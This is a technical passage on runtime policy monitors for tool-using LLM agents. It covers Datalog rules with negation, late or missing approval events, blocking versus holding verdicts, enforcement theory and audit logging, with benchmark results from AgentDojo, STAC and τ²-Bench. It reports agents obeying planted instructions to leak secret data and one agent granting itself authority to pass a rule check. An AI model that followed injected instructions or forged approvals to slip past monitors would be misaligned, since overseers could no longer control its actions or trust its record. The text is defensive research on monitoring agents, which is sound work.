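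The wait is short. In the airline tests with 32 agents running at once, the monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision, including synchronisation and queuing.

The guarantee covers only events with a path to the action. If the manager approves B but the agent never reads the approval, FORGE does not wait for it. A rule that checks the payment's dependencies for an approval will treat B as unapproved, even if the manager signed a minute before the payment. That is reasonable if the policy is about whether the agent acted on an approval. An auditor who only wants to know whether a signature existed at that time should check the approval system's log.

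Palumbo and colleagues describe a gap in the synchronisation, which assumes that an instrumented method registers its events before anything else can use them. If a method starts several tasks at once and no finer instrumentation covers their messages, the engine can receive a query while the method is still running and evaluate it on an incomplete graph.

The effect of such a gap depends on the negation count. If the missing event is an approval, the engine wrongly denies the payment, and the agent can try again. If it is a revocation, or the outside document in the rule about tainted emails, the engine wrongly allows the action.

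Extra edges have the opposite effects. They can make the tainted-email rule block more, which is why Palumbo and colleagues call them conservative. But if a rule denies a payment unless its dependencies include an approval, an extra edge from an unrelated approval can let the payment through. Such edges are common because FORGE makes each model response depend on every message in the history it received. A rule about approvals therefore needs to specify which invoice the approval is for.

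### One verdict for all equivalent orders

Concurrent events can arrive in different orders, but a monitor that reads events as a sequence receives them in only one. In the original invoice run, the receipt for A and the approval of B could easily have arrived in the opposite order, and the verdict should not depend on which came first. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, constructs monitors whose verdicts are guaranteed not to depend on the order in which concurrent events arrive.

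The user specifies which actions are independent. Two sequences are equivalent if swapping neighbouring independent actions turns one into the other. Leucker uses a version of LTL in which a formula is true or false of a class of equivalent sequences. The monitor gives the three verdicts of LTL3, but for each sequence that could extend the current one, it applies the formula to that sequence's class instead of to the sequence itself.

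Equivalent prefixes get the same verdict, because the verdict on a prefix depends only on the formula's values over its continuations. If two prefixes u and v are equivalent, so are uw and vw for any continuation w, and the formula therefore has the same value for both.

Leucker builds the monitor like an LTL3 monitor, except that its automata must accept every order in a class. This can make the monitor enormous, since its size can grow faster with the formula's length than any fixed-height tower of exponentials. Leucker leaves an implementation to future work, along with the past-time operators that past-bounded rules would use. A less demanding approach is to write an ordinary LTL formula, use an existing algorithm to check that it treats equivalent sequences alike, and then build an ordinary monitor.

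For short Datalog rules, a reviewer can do a similar check by reading:

| Rule | Events whose order matters |
|---|---|
| Paid twice | None |
| P1, original | None |
| P3, original | Approval and revocation of the same invoice |
| P1, rewritten | Approval and payment of the same invoice |
| P3, rewritten | Approval, revocation and payment of the same invoice |
| Receipt within three events | All events of the run, because the rule counts them |

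All other pairs can count as independent. The last row is another reason to measure deadlines in clock time.

The theorem does not solve the late-approval problem. Under rewritten P1, the approval and the payment of B are dependent, so the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 is not equivalent to the true one, and the monitor may give a wrong final verdict. Another component, such as FORGE's synchronisation, still has to deliver dependent events in the right order.

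### Approvals that never become events

Waiting does not help if an approval is never recorded. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* shows what happens to rules with "not" when the record is missing an approval. For the experiments, recorded runs were replayed through MonPoly, a monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, without running any agents. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, and 483 came from STAC, a collection of attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one.

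They wrote five generic rules, all with the same structure:

```
violation(I) :- risky(I), not approved_before(I).
```

The five kinds of risky action are deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating a device. The words in a tool's name determine how it is classified. A tool with "transfer" in its name counts as moving money, and one with "approve" or "confirm" counts as an approval. In one STAC chain, the agent calls confirm_for_deletion before delete, so it does not violate the rule.

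| Recorded runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Attack chains in STAC, at the harmful last step | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Across the 22 models in the collection, detection ranged from 48.4 to 91.7 percent. Software errors are unlikely to explain the STAC result, because three other monitors flagged the same 347 chains.

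Checking the history of a run made no difference on AgentDojo, because none of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval event. "No earlier approval" was therefore true at every risky action, and the rule reduced to risky(I). A list of suspicious words would have produced the same verdicts. The consequence is clearest in the banking tasks, because users and attackers both want the agent to move money. The rules flagged 97.4 percent of the successful attacks there and 79.2 percent of the harmless runs.

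These approvals never happened, because each AgentDojo run has a single user message, which sets the task, and the user gets no later turn in which to approve anything. The closed-world reading was therefore correct, but every payment breaks the rule, so the rule cannot separate good payments from bad ones. A user who asks for a payment has arguably already authorised it. Palumbo and colleagues follow this idea in their own AgentDojo policy, which checks whether the user requested the action's effect. When they added it to a defence that repeats the user's request, successful attacks fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, and completed harmless tasks fell from 83.7 to 62.5 percent.

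In other collections, approvals do happen but do not appear as events. The researchers searched 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, whose policy requires the agent to obtain the customer's consent before it changes anything. In 52.5 percent of them, a customer explicitly gives permission before such a change. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval, so a monitor that looked only at tool calls would treat every one of these changes as unapproved. Here the closed-world reading is false. (The runs include no attacks, so they cannot show how much the consent messages would improve detection.)

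In STAC, tool names reveal approvals in 6 chains. A strict search of the users' messages finds approvals in 39, but only 3 of those approvals come before the harmful step, so extracting approvals better would change few of the verdicts on STAC.

A negated condition helps when the record contains the relevant facts. In one experiment, a condition on the payee replaced the approval condition in the money rule, so that the rule reports a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. On the banking tasks, this change reduced the share of harmless runs with a reported violation from 44 to 24 percent, but it also reduced detection from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. There were only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell across 700 harmless banking runs pooled from all the models. The new condition changed 75 verdicts, and each change removed a false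 alarm.

A wrongly recorded approval has the opposite effect and can hide a real violation. The first version of the word list contained "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack". Every call to invite_user_to_slack therefore counted as an approval and kept the rules from firing for the rest of the run. Correcting the list raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3 to 63.9 percent. A forged fact can also make a negated condition false, so the facts that a rule negates must come from a trusted source.

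### When the violations appeared

For a monitor meant to prevent harm, when a rule fires matters as much as the detection rate. In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call. In 17.7 percent, a rule fired only at that call, and in 29.9 percent, no rule fired. In the early cases, the median lead was one tool call.

These figures probably overstate how often the monitor recognised an attack in time. The rules respond to the kind of action, so an early violation may concern an email the user asked for. The replay also cannot show what an agent would have done if a monitor had blocked its call. The researchers recommend using the generic rules to choose which runs a person should review, rather than to block calls.

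### Twelve fields for each event

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes that benchmarks record twelve fields with every event. The right-hand column gives a use for each group in the accounting example:

| Fields | Possible use |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Checking deadlines and expired approvals |
| actor, tool, action, object, recipient | Identifying who paid which invoice to whom |
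| approval_id, session_id | Linking a payment to its approval and its session |
| state_before, state_after | Checking what the payment changed |
| source, trust_domain | Checking where a fact came from |

The collections in the study include the tool and the action, and sometimes the object or recipient, but none has real timestamps. The software that runs the agent has all twelve values when it makes a tool call, so recording them would take little extra work. But an approval_id field stays empty if the user never gets a chance to approve, so the researchers also ask for benchmarks in which the user can reply to a proposed action.

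The approval_id field would also help with late events. If the payment tool requires an approval ID, a payment without one is a violation as soon as the payment arrives, and no late event can change that, because the field is part of the payment event. If the payment includes an ID but the approval has not arrived, the monitor can wait for that one event. It then has to check that the approval is for the right invoice.

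### Declaring which relations are complete

The closed-world assumption treats every relation as complete. It is safer to declare relations complete one at a time. Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld developed this idea in the 1990s for a software agent that used Unix commands, and called it *local closed-world* information. After the agent lists a directory, it can conclude that a file missing from the list is not in that directory, but it can conclude nothing about directories it has not listed.

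For rewritten P1, let complete(approve, I) mean that the record contains every approval made before event I:

```
violation(I, X)  :- pay(I, X), not approved_before(X, I),
                    complete(approve, I).
unknown(I, X)    :- pay(I, X), not approved_before(X, I),
                    not complete(approve, I).
```

In the variant run, the payment arrives before the approval, so the monitor reports unknown(5, B). It drops that entry when the approval (event 4) arrives, and it never reports a violation. If there had been no approval, the approval system would eventually confirm that it had delivered everything up to event 5. This confirmation would act like a closing event for the past, and the monitor would then report a final violation verdict. If nobody can give such a confirmation, the result stays "unknown". In Hellerstein's terms, "unknown" needs no commitment, because either verdict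 can still follow it.

An "unknown" verdict concerns something that has already happened or failed to happen, and someone has to obtain the missing part of the record to resolve it. An "inconclusive" verdict in LTL3 depends instead on what the agent and others do next.

Not every verdict needs every relation to be complete. For a payment or invoice that is already in the record, the requirements are:

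| Rule | For a violation | For a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Paid twice | Nothing | Payments |
| P1, rewritten | Approvals | Nothing |
| P2 with a deadline | Receipts | Nothing |
| P3, rewritten | Approvals | Revocations |

The negation count gives a first version of this table. A missing fact can produce a false violation if its count is odd, or hide a real one if its count is even. A clean result for the whole run also requires a complete record of payments. FORGE, for example, does not capture data that an agent's code writes directly to a network socket. If the agent can pay through such a channel, a monitor cannot certify that every payment had an approval.

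The people who run the recording system should be the ones to declare its log complete, because they can list all the ways an approval can happen. If managers sometimes approve invoices by email, the approval system's log is incomplete. It may still be complete for invoices above 10,000 dollars, if the software accepts approvals for those only through the system. The declaration can then be limited to those invoices, and the monitor returns "unknown" for smaller invoices with no recorded approval.

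A reviewer can quickly check a declaration by deleting the negated condition from the rule and replaying recorded runs. If no verdict changes, the condition has had no effect, and the rule has only been reporting every payment. On AgentDojo, this test would have exposed the problem before anyone interpreted the 70.1 percent. The test does not show why the condition had no effect, so the reviewer then has to read some of the runs. In τ-bench, the reviewer would find the customers' consent in the messages, while in AgentDojo, the runs would show that the user never had a chance to answer.

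## Deciding what to do on a verdict that may change

At event 4 of the invoice run, the agent asks to pay B, which nobody has approved. Under the original P1, a manager can still correct this by approving B, and one does at event 6. But the monitor has to decide at event 4 whether to let the payment through.

### Which mistakes can the team reverse?

If the monitor releases a payment to a fraudulent supplier, the money is probably lost, but if it blocks a legitimate payment, the agent can ask again. Wrongly allowing other tool calls does less harm, since looking up an invoice changes nothing and the agent can delete a draft it should not have written. A team should therefore sort the agent's tools by how hard their effects are to reverse before choosing a response to each verdict.

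Blocking has costs too, such as a late fee. Suppose the company accepts late approvals. Let p be the probability that nobody ever approves the invoice, L the loss from an unapproved payment, and D the cost of delaying a payment that somebody approves later. Holding the payment is cheaper on average if

```
p × L  >  (1 − p) × D
```

With a loss of 5,000 dollars and a delay cost of 10 dollars, holding is the better choice whenever p is above about 0.2 percent. That would include a case where managers eventually approved 99.7 percent of such invoices.

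The monitor's own responses also differ in how easily the team can reverse them:

| Response | How to reverse it | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Log the verdict | Add a later entry | Always |
| Warn a person | Send a correction | A provisional violation that somebody can still fix |
| Hold the action | Release or cancel it | A missing fact that may still arrive |
| Block the action | Let the agent ask again | A precondition that fails now |
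| Release the action | Often impossible | No objection, and a record that is complete so far |
| Report an incident | Difficult | A final violation |

An irreversible response needs a final verdict, one that no later event can change. If the monitor reported B to the auditors at event 4 under the original P1, the report would be wrong by event 6. If it instead told the accountant that B has no approval *yet*, the message would be correct, and the monitor could withdraw the alarm at event 6 by telling the accountant that the approval has arrived.

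Some responses are available only at certain moments. In *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, Cassar (2018) distinguishes monitors that only flag violations, those that limit the damage afterwards, and those that prevent violations. In the original invoice run, the monitor only observed events, so after event 4 it could warn or help repair the damage but could no longer block that event.

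Some monitors let the rule writer specify the response in the rule itself. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers four responses: ask the user, have the language model re-examine its plan, take another action, or stop. In the paper's example, the agent must ask before it transfers money to anyone who is not a verified family member. This condition contains a "not", but if the list of relatives is incomplete, at worst the agent asks the user unnecessarily.

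### FORGE's decision procedure

Once FORGE's engine has evaluated the policy for a candidate action, the monitor decides in this order:

```
if the engine derived deny(a):         block
else if the engine derived allow(a):   release
else:                                  apply the default
```

A denial always wins, so nobody can cancel a prohibition by adding a permission. The operator chooses the default. If the default is "allow", permission rules have no effect, because the monitor releases every action without a denial anyway. Written as Datalog, the two settings are:

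```
% default "allow"
release(I)  :- request_pay(I, X), not deny(I).

% default "deny"
release(I)  :- request_pay(I, X), allow(I), not deny(I).
```

In the first version, the release depends on negation as failure, as the push did in the coding example. This remains true even if the rule writer removes every "not" from the denial rules. A revocation that would have led to a denial cannot stop the payment if it arrives after the release, because the money has already left the account.

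The second version also requires a derived permission. For P1 and P3, the two approaches fail in different ways:

| What goes wrong | Denial rules, default "allow" | Permission rules, default "deny" |
|---|---|---|
| An approval is missing from the record | Blocks the payment | Blocks the payment |
| A rule misspells the payment tool's name | Releases every payment | Blocks every payment |
| The company adds a payment tool that no rule mentions | Releases its payments | Blocks its payments |
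| A revocation is missing from the record (P3) | Releases the payment | Releases the payment |

For the second row, Palumbo and colleagues warn that a rule based on a wrong assumption about tool names or message roles may never match, and that the engine reports no error. A denial rule with this fault can go unnoticed for months, whereas a permission rule that never matches prevents the agent from working, so somebody notices within the hour.

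The third row is also realistic. When Kekatos and colleagues audited the tools of their medical-evacuation agent, they found three that could put a casualty record in a forbidden place without passing the location check. An empty field can leave a similar gap. One of FORGE's rules denies certain messages if their destination does not come from a trusted source. A message with no destination would have passed this rule, so the policy has a second rule against missing destinations.

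In the last row, requiring permission does not help, because the permission rule for P3 also depends on a negation. The rule needs a standing approval, and the engine treats an approval as standing whenever it finds no revocation.

Palumbo and colleagues tried both approaches on an agent that reads classified files and sends emails. One policy permits reading and sending only at suitable clearance levels. The other denies external emails once untrusted text and sensitive data have both reached the agent. They ran GPT-4.1-mini five times in each configuration. Without the monitor, the agent followed a planted instruction and leaked secret merger plans every time, even though its prompt prohibited this. With either policy, it never leaked them and completed the harmless task in every trial. Five trials are too few to rank the two approaches.

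### Denied for now

A denial is a verdict on one request. If the monitor blocks the payment of B at event 4, the payment does not happen, so the run has not broken the rule. For this reason, Palumbo and colleagues count denials and violations separately.

Confusing attempted calls with executed ones can distort a safety figure considerably. AgentDojo's scoring counts some attacks as successful if the agent only attempts the harmful calls. It counted 43 successes in 4,745 attacked runs that used FORGE's main policy and a defence that repeats the user's request. In 33 of those 43, FORGE had refused every one of the attacker's calls. Only the other 10 attacks had the intended effect, which lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0.2 percent.

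Whether the agent can succeed with a new request depends on why the monitor denied the first one. In an example from SASY's *How Enforcement Works*, the agent tries to cancel a reservation, and the monitor denies the request with a message to look up the details first. The request was denied because a fact was missing, and the agent can supply it by looking up the details, so the second attempt succeeds.

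FORGE's rule against emails from an agent that has seen both untrusted and sensitive data works differently because both facts stay in the record, so every further attempt that depends on them will fail too. The negation count from the section on unstable rules helps to tell these cases apart. If new facts in some relation can remove the denial, the message to the agent should name those facts. Otherwise, it should tell the agent to stop trying.

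FORGE's messages do this in both cases. For the email, the message says the agent should not write to external addresses. For an unapproved query to the drug database, it says the agent should keep calling the registration tool until it has approval, even if the first attempt fails.

Such explanations seem to help. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked tool calls on τ²-Bench for five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Explaining a denial reduced repeated blocked calls and raised task success over a bare refusal for four of the five models. The monitor can also look for a small correction to a refused call. Of 252 calls refused because of their argument values, it could correct 88 in a way that the policy provably permits. The median time was 2 milliseconds.

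### Do agents recover?

In most tests, agents usually finished the task after a denial:

| Test | Runs with a denial | Completed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| MALADE, drug research | 15 of 15 | 15 (100%) |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 68 of 600 | 52 (76%) |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 131 of 1,368 | 108 (82%) |
| AgentDojo, runs without an attack | 151 of 485 | 36 (24%) |
| Medical evacuation, scripted planner | 308 of 400 | 248 (81%) |

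The first four rows come from Palumbo and colleagues. They ran MALADE, the group of agents that needs a new approval for each session with the drug database, with GPT-4.1, five times on each of three questions. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries, and no trial complied with the policy. With FORGE, they made no unauthorised queries. The answers were correct in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE. FORGE raised the mean run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the mean cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, mainly because agents had to register and repeat their queries.

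The τ²-Bench trials used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as agents. Each model attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times with FORGE and four times without it, for a total of 1,968 trials in each condition. FORGE raised average success from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 63.0 to 77.5 percent, while Gemini fell from 82.5 to 81.0 percent.

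*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives a plausible reason why blocking actions makes an agent more successful. On a benchmark that scores the final state of a database, one wrong change can make the task impossible to complete, so a monitor that prevents the change leaves the agent able to finish. But such scores are a poor measure of compliance. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked at product data before the customer had logged in, and 13 of these trials still received full marks.

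The AgentDojo result is much worse, perhaps because the user sends only one message, so if a request that FORGE's policy requires is missing, it can't arrive later. In MALADE, by contrast, the agent can obtain the missing approval itself by calling a tool.

Agents cannot recover if the rule is wrong. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline policy into Datalog five times, and tested each translation five times on each of three tasks. Eight of the 75 trials failed. In seven of those, all from the same task, the translation blocked a cancellation because it required a reason for the cancellation, or a confirmation in the customer's latest message, where the airline's policy did not. A handwritten policy passed all its trials.

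None of these experiments compares a stable rule with an unstable version of the same rule, or denying an action with holding it. No published study seems to have made either comparison. FORGE evaluates all its rules at the moment of a request, so the tests show what happens after a denial, but not after a monitor raises an alarm and later withdraws it.

### Choosing which verdicts block

A monitor with more than two verdicts needs a *blocking set*, the verdicts on which it refuses an action. Kekatos and colleagues tested two such sets on nine attacks and nine harmless runs of their evacuation agent. (Presumed violations in their monitor rest on keyword matches.)

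| The monitor refuses | Successful attacks | Harmless runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Definite violations only | 1 of 9 (11%) | 0 of 9 |
| Definite and presumed violations | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The attack that made the difference involved a casualty record that had no classification marking, and the monitor recognised the record only by words in its text. With the smaller blocking set, the monitor passed the call to an operator instead of refusing it, and the researchers counted the attack as a success. In practice, the outcome would depend on whether the call waits for the operator's answer.

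The larger set looks better here, but it was tested on only nine attacks. Although none succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 30 percent. With the larger set, the monitor also made no mistakes on 400 randomised scenarios in each of two domains, all built around the same kinds of attack. In the experiment with the scripted planner, the two sets gave identical results because no presumed violation occurred.

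That experiment does show that refusing can reduce deliveries. Without the monitor, the planner delivered every record but broke the rules in 77 percent of episodes. With it, there were no violations, but deliveries fell to 85 percent. The planner gave up in 60 episodes, all because it could not reach any permitted facility. Refusing was correct in those episodes, but retrying could not have led to a delivery.

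For verdicts that later events can change, one blocking set does not suit all rules. The monitor can ask what the verdict would be if it released the requested payment:

| Requested payment | Verdict after release | Refuse permanent violations only | Refuse temporary ones too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second payment of A, rule against paying twice | Permanently violated | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Payment of B without approval, P1 | Temporarily violated | Releases it | Blocks it until approval |
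| Any first payment, P2 | Temporarily violated | Releases it | Blocks it for ever |

If the monitor blocks only actions that cause permanent violations, it never stops a payment under P1. If it also blocks actions that cause temporary ones, it stops every payment under P2, since no receipt can exist before the payment. The team has to choose for each rule whether a temporary violation blocks the action. The rewritten P1 avoids the problem because an unapproved payment violates it permanently, and the monitor can check P2 when the agent asks to finish.

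### What blocking and holding can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studies the limits of monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He describes these monitors as *security automata*. The automaton changes state with each permitted step, and the monitor halts the program if the current state has no transition for the next step. One of his examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

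Schneider uses unfinished runs to prove that such monitors can enforce only safety rules. Suppose a prefix breaks the rule but some extension would satisfy it. The program might stop before completing that extension, so the monitor has to prevent the prefix, even though the finished run could have satisfied the rule.

For the original P1, this means preventing every payment that has no approval at that moment. A monitor that can only halt a run therefore enforces the rewritten P1, even if the company intended the original. The original P1 still holds, because a finished run in which every payment has an earlier approval satisfies it too. Schneider notes that, in general, enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one but stops some acceptable runs.

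This does not work for P3. The rewritten P3 allows the payment of A at event 3, but the revocation at event 7 then breaks the original rule. The monitor controls the agent's payment tool but cannot stop the manager from revoking an approval. To guarantee the original P3, the monitor would have to refuse all payments or hold them until managers could no longer revoke approvals.

FORGE returns a message to the agent instead of halting it. According to Schneider, letting a monitor choose between halting and notifying does not increase the set of rules it can enforce. A halting monitor cannot enforce a limit in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops. It can enforce a limit in steps, because a halted program takes no more steps. Halting the agent after a payment would keep it within such a limit, but an accountant would still not have the receipt.

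Monitors that can hold back or add actions can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models them as *edit automata*. The monitor keeps the program's actions in a queue while the program continues as if they had taken effect. Once the queued actions complete a sequence that satisfies the rule, the monitor carries them out. The output must always satisfy the rule, and a run that already satisfied it must come out unchanged or equivalent.

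In the invoice run, the monitor would hold the payment of B at event 4, let the agent file the receipt for A at event 5, and pay B after the approval at event 6. If the approval never came, the monitor would cancel the payment. This enforces the original P1 while still allowing runs in which the approval arrives late, provided the company does not mind the delay. The monitor should tell the agent that the payment is waiting. If it reported that the payment had gone through, the agent might tell the supplier so. The monitor should also check the policy again before it releases the payment, in case the invoice has changed.

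Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every *renewal property* that a program can check on finite runs and that the empty run satisfies. In a renewal property, an endless run is valid exactly if infinitely many of its prefixes are. All safety rules are renewal properties, and so are some rules that require something to happen later. P2 does not qualify on endless runs, because an agent could always pay the next invoice before it files the previous receipt. Every payment would eventually get its receipt, but one receipt would always be missing, so the monitor would hold the queue for ever.

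When all runs end, every rule is a renewal property, and in theory P2 becomes enforceable. In practice, though, a monitor cannot hold an action whose consequences the agent needs. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email to which the agent expects a reply. A payment is similar, because the supplier issues no receipt for money still in the queue. The monitor could instead release the payment and file a missing receipt itself, if it has the document and the access rights.

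*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends this theory to agents with tools. One of its example policies forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of the test for personal data, so a monitor can enforce the policy perfectly and still let through an address that the test missed.

### What to store in the audit log

If a log contains only "violation: invoice B", an auditor cannot tell whether the monitor was mistaken, the approval came later, or somebody has altered the record. Each entry should therefore contain the verdict, its status and the last event that the monitor had seen:

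| Entry | Rule and invoice | Verdict | Status | Last event seen | Replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1, B | Violation | Provisional | 4 | |
| 2 | P1, B | No violation | Final | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | P3, A | Violation | Provisional | 7 | |
| 4 | P3, A | Violation | Final | 8 | 3 |

Recording the last event matters most for rules with "not". If the agent pays A twice, the log can list the two payments as evidence. A missing approval leaves no event to list, so the auditor can check the entry only by replaying the rule on the events the monitor had at the time. When events can arrive late, the highest event number does not identify those events. A monitor that has received events 1, 2, 3 and 5 would store 5, and the auditor would wrongly include event 4. In FORGE, the number of the last update would identify exactly what the engine had.

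Entry 4 repeats the verdict of entry 3, but the change of status should have its own line because it may trigger a response, such as a report to the auditors. The log should also include denials, with the reason and the policy version.

The log should also record who issued each approval. In one of Kekatos and colleagues' tests, the agent granted itself the authority to release a casualty record, which satisfied the rule requiring one. They now record who issued each authority and ignore any that the agent issued itself.

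When the monitor withdraws an alarm, it should add a new entry and keep the old one. An accountant may have called the supplier about invoice B between events 4 and 6, and entry 1 is the only record of why.
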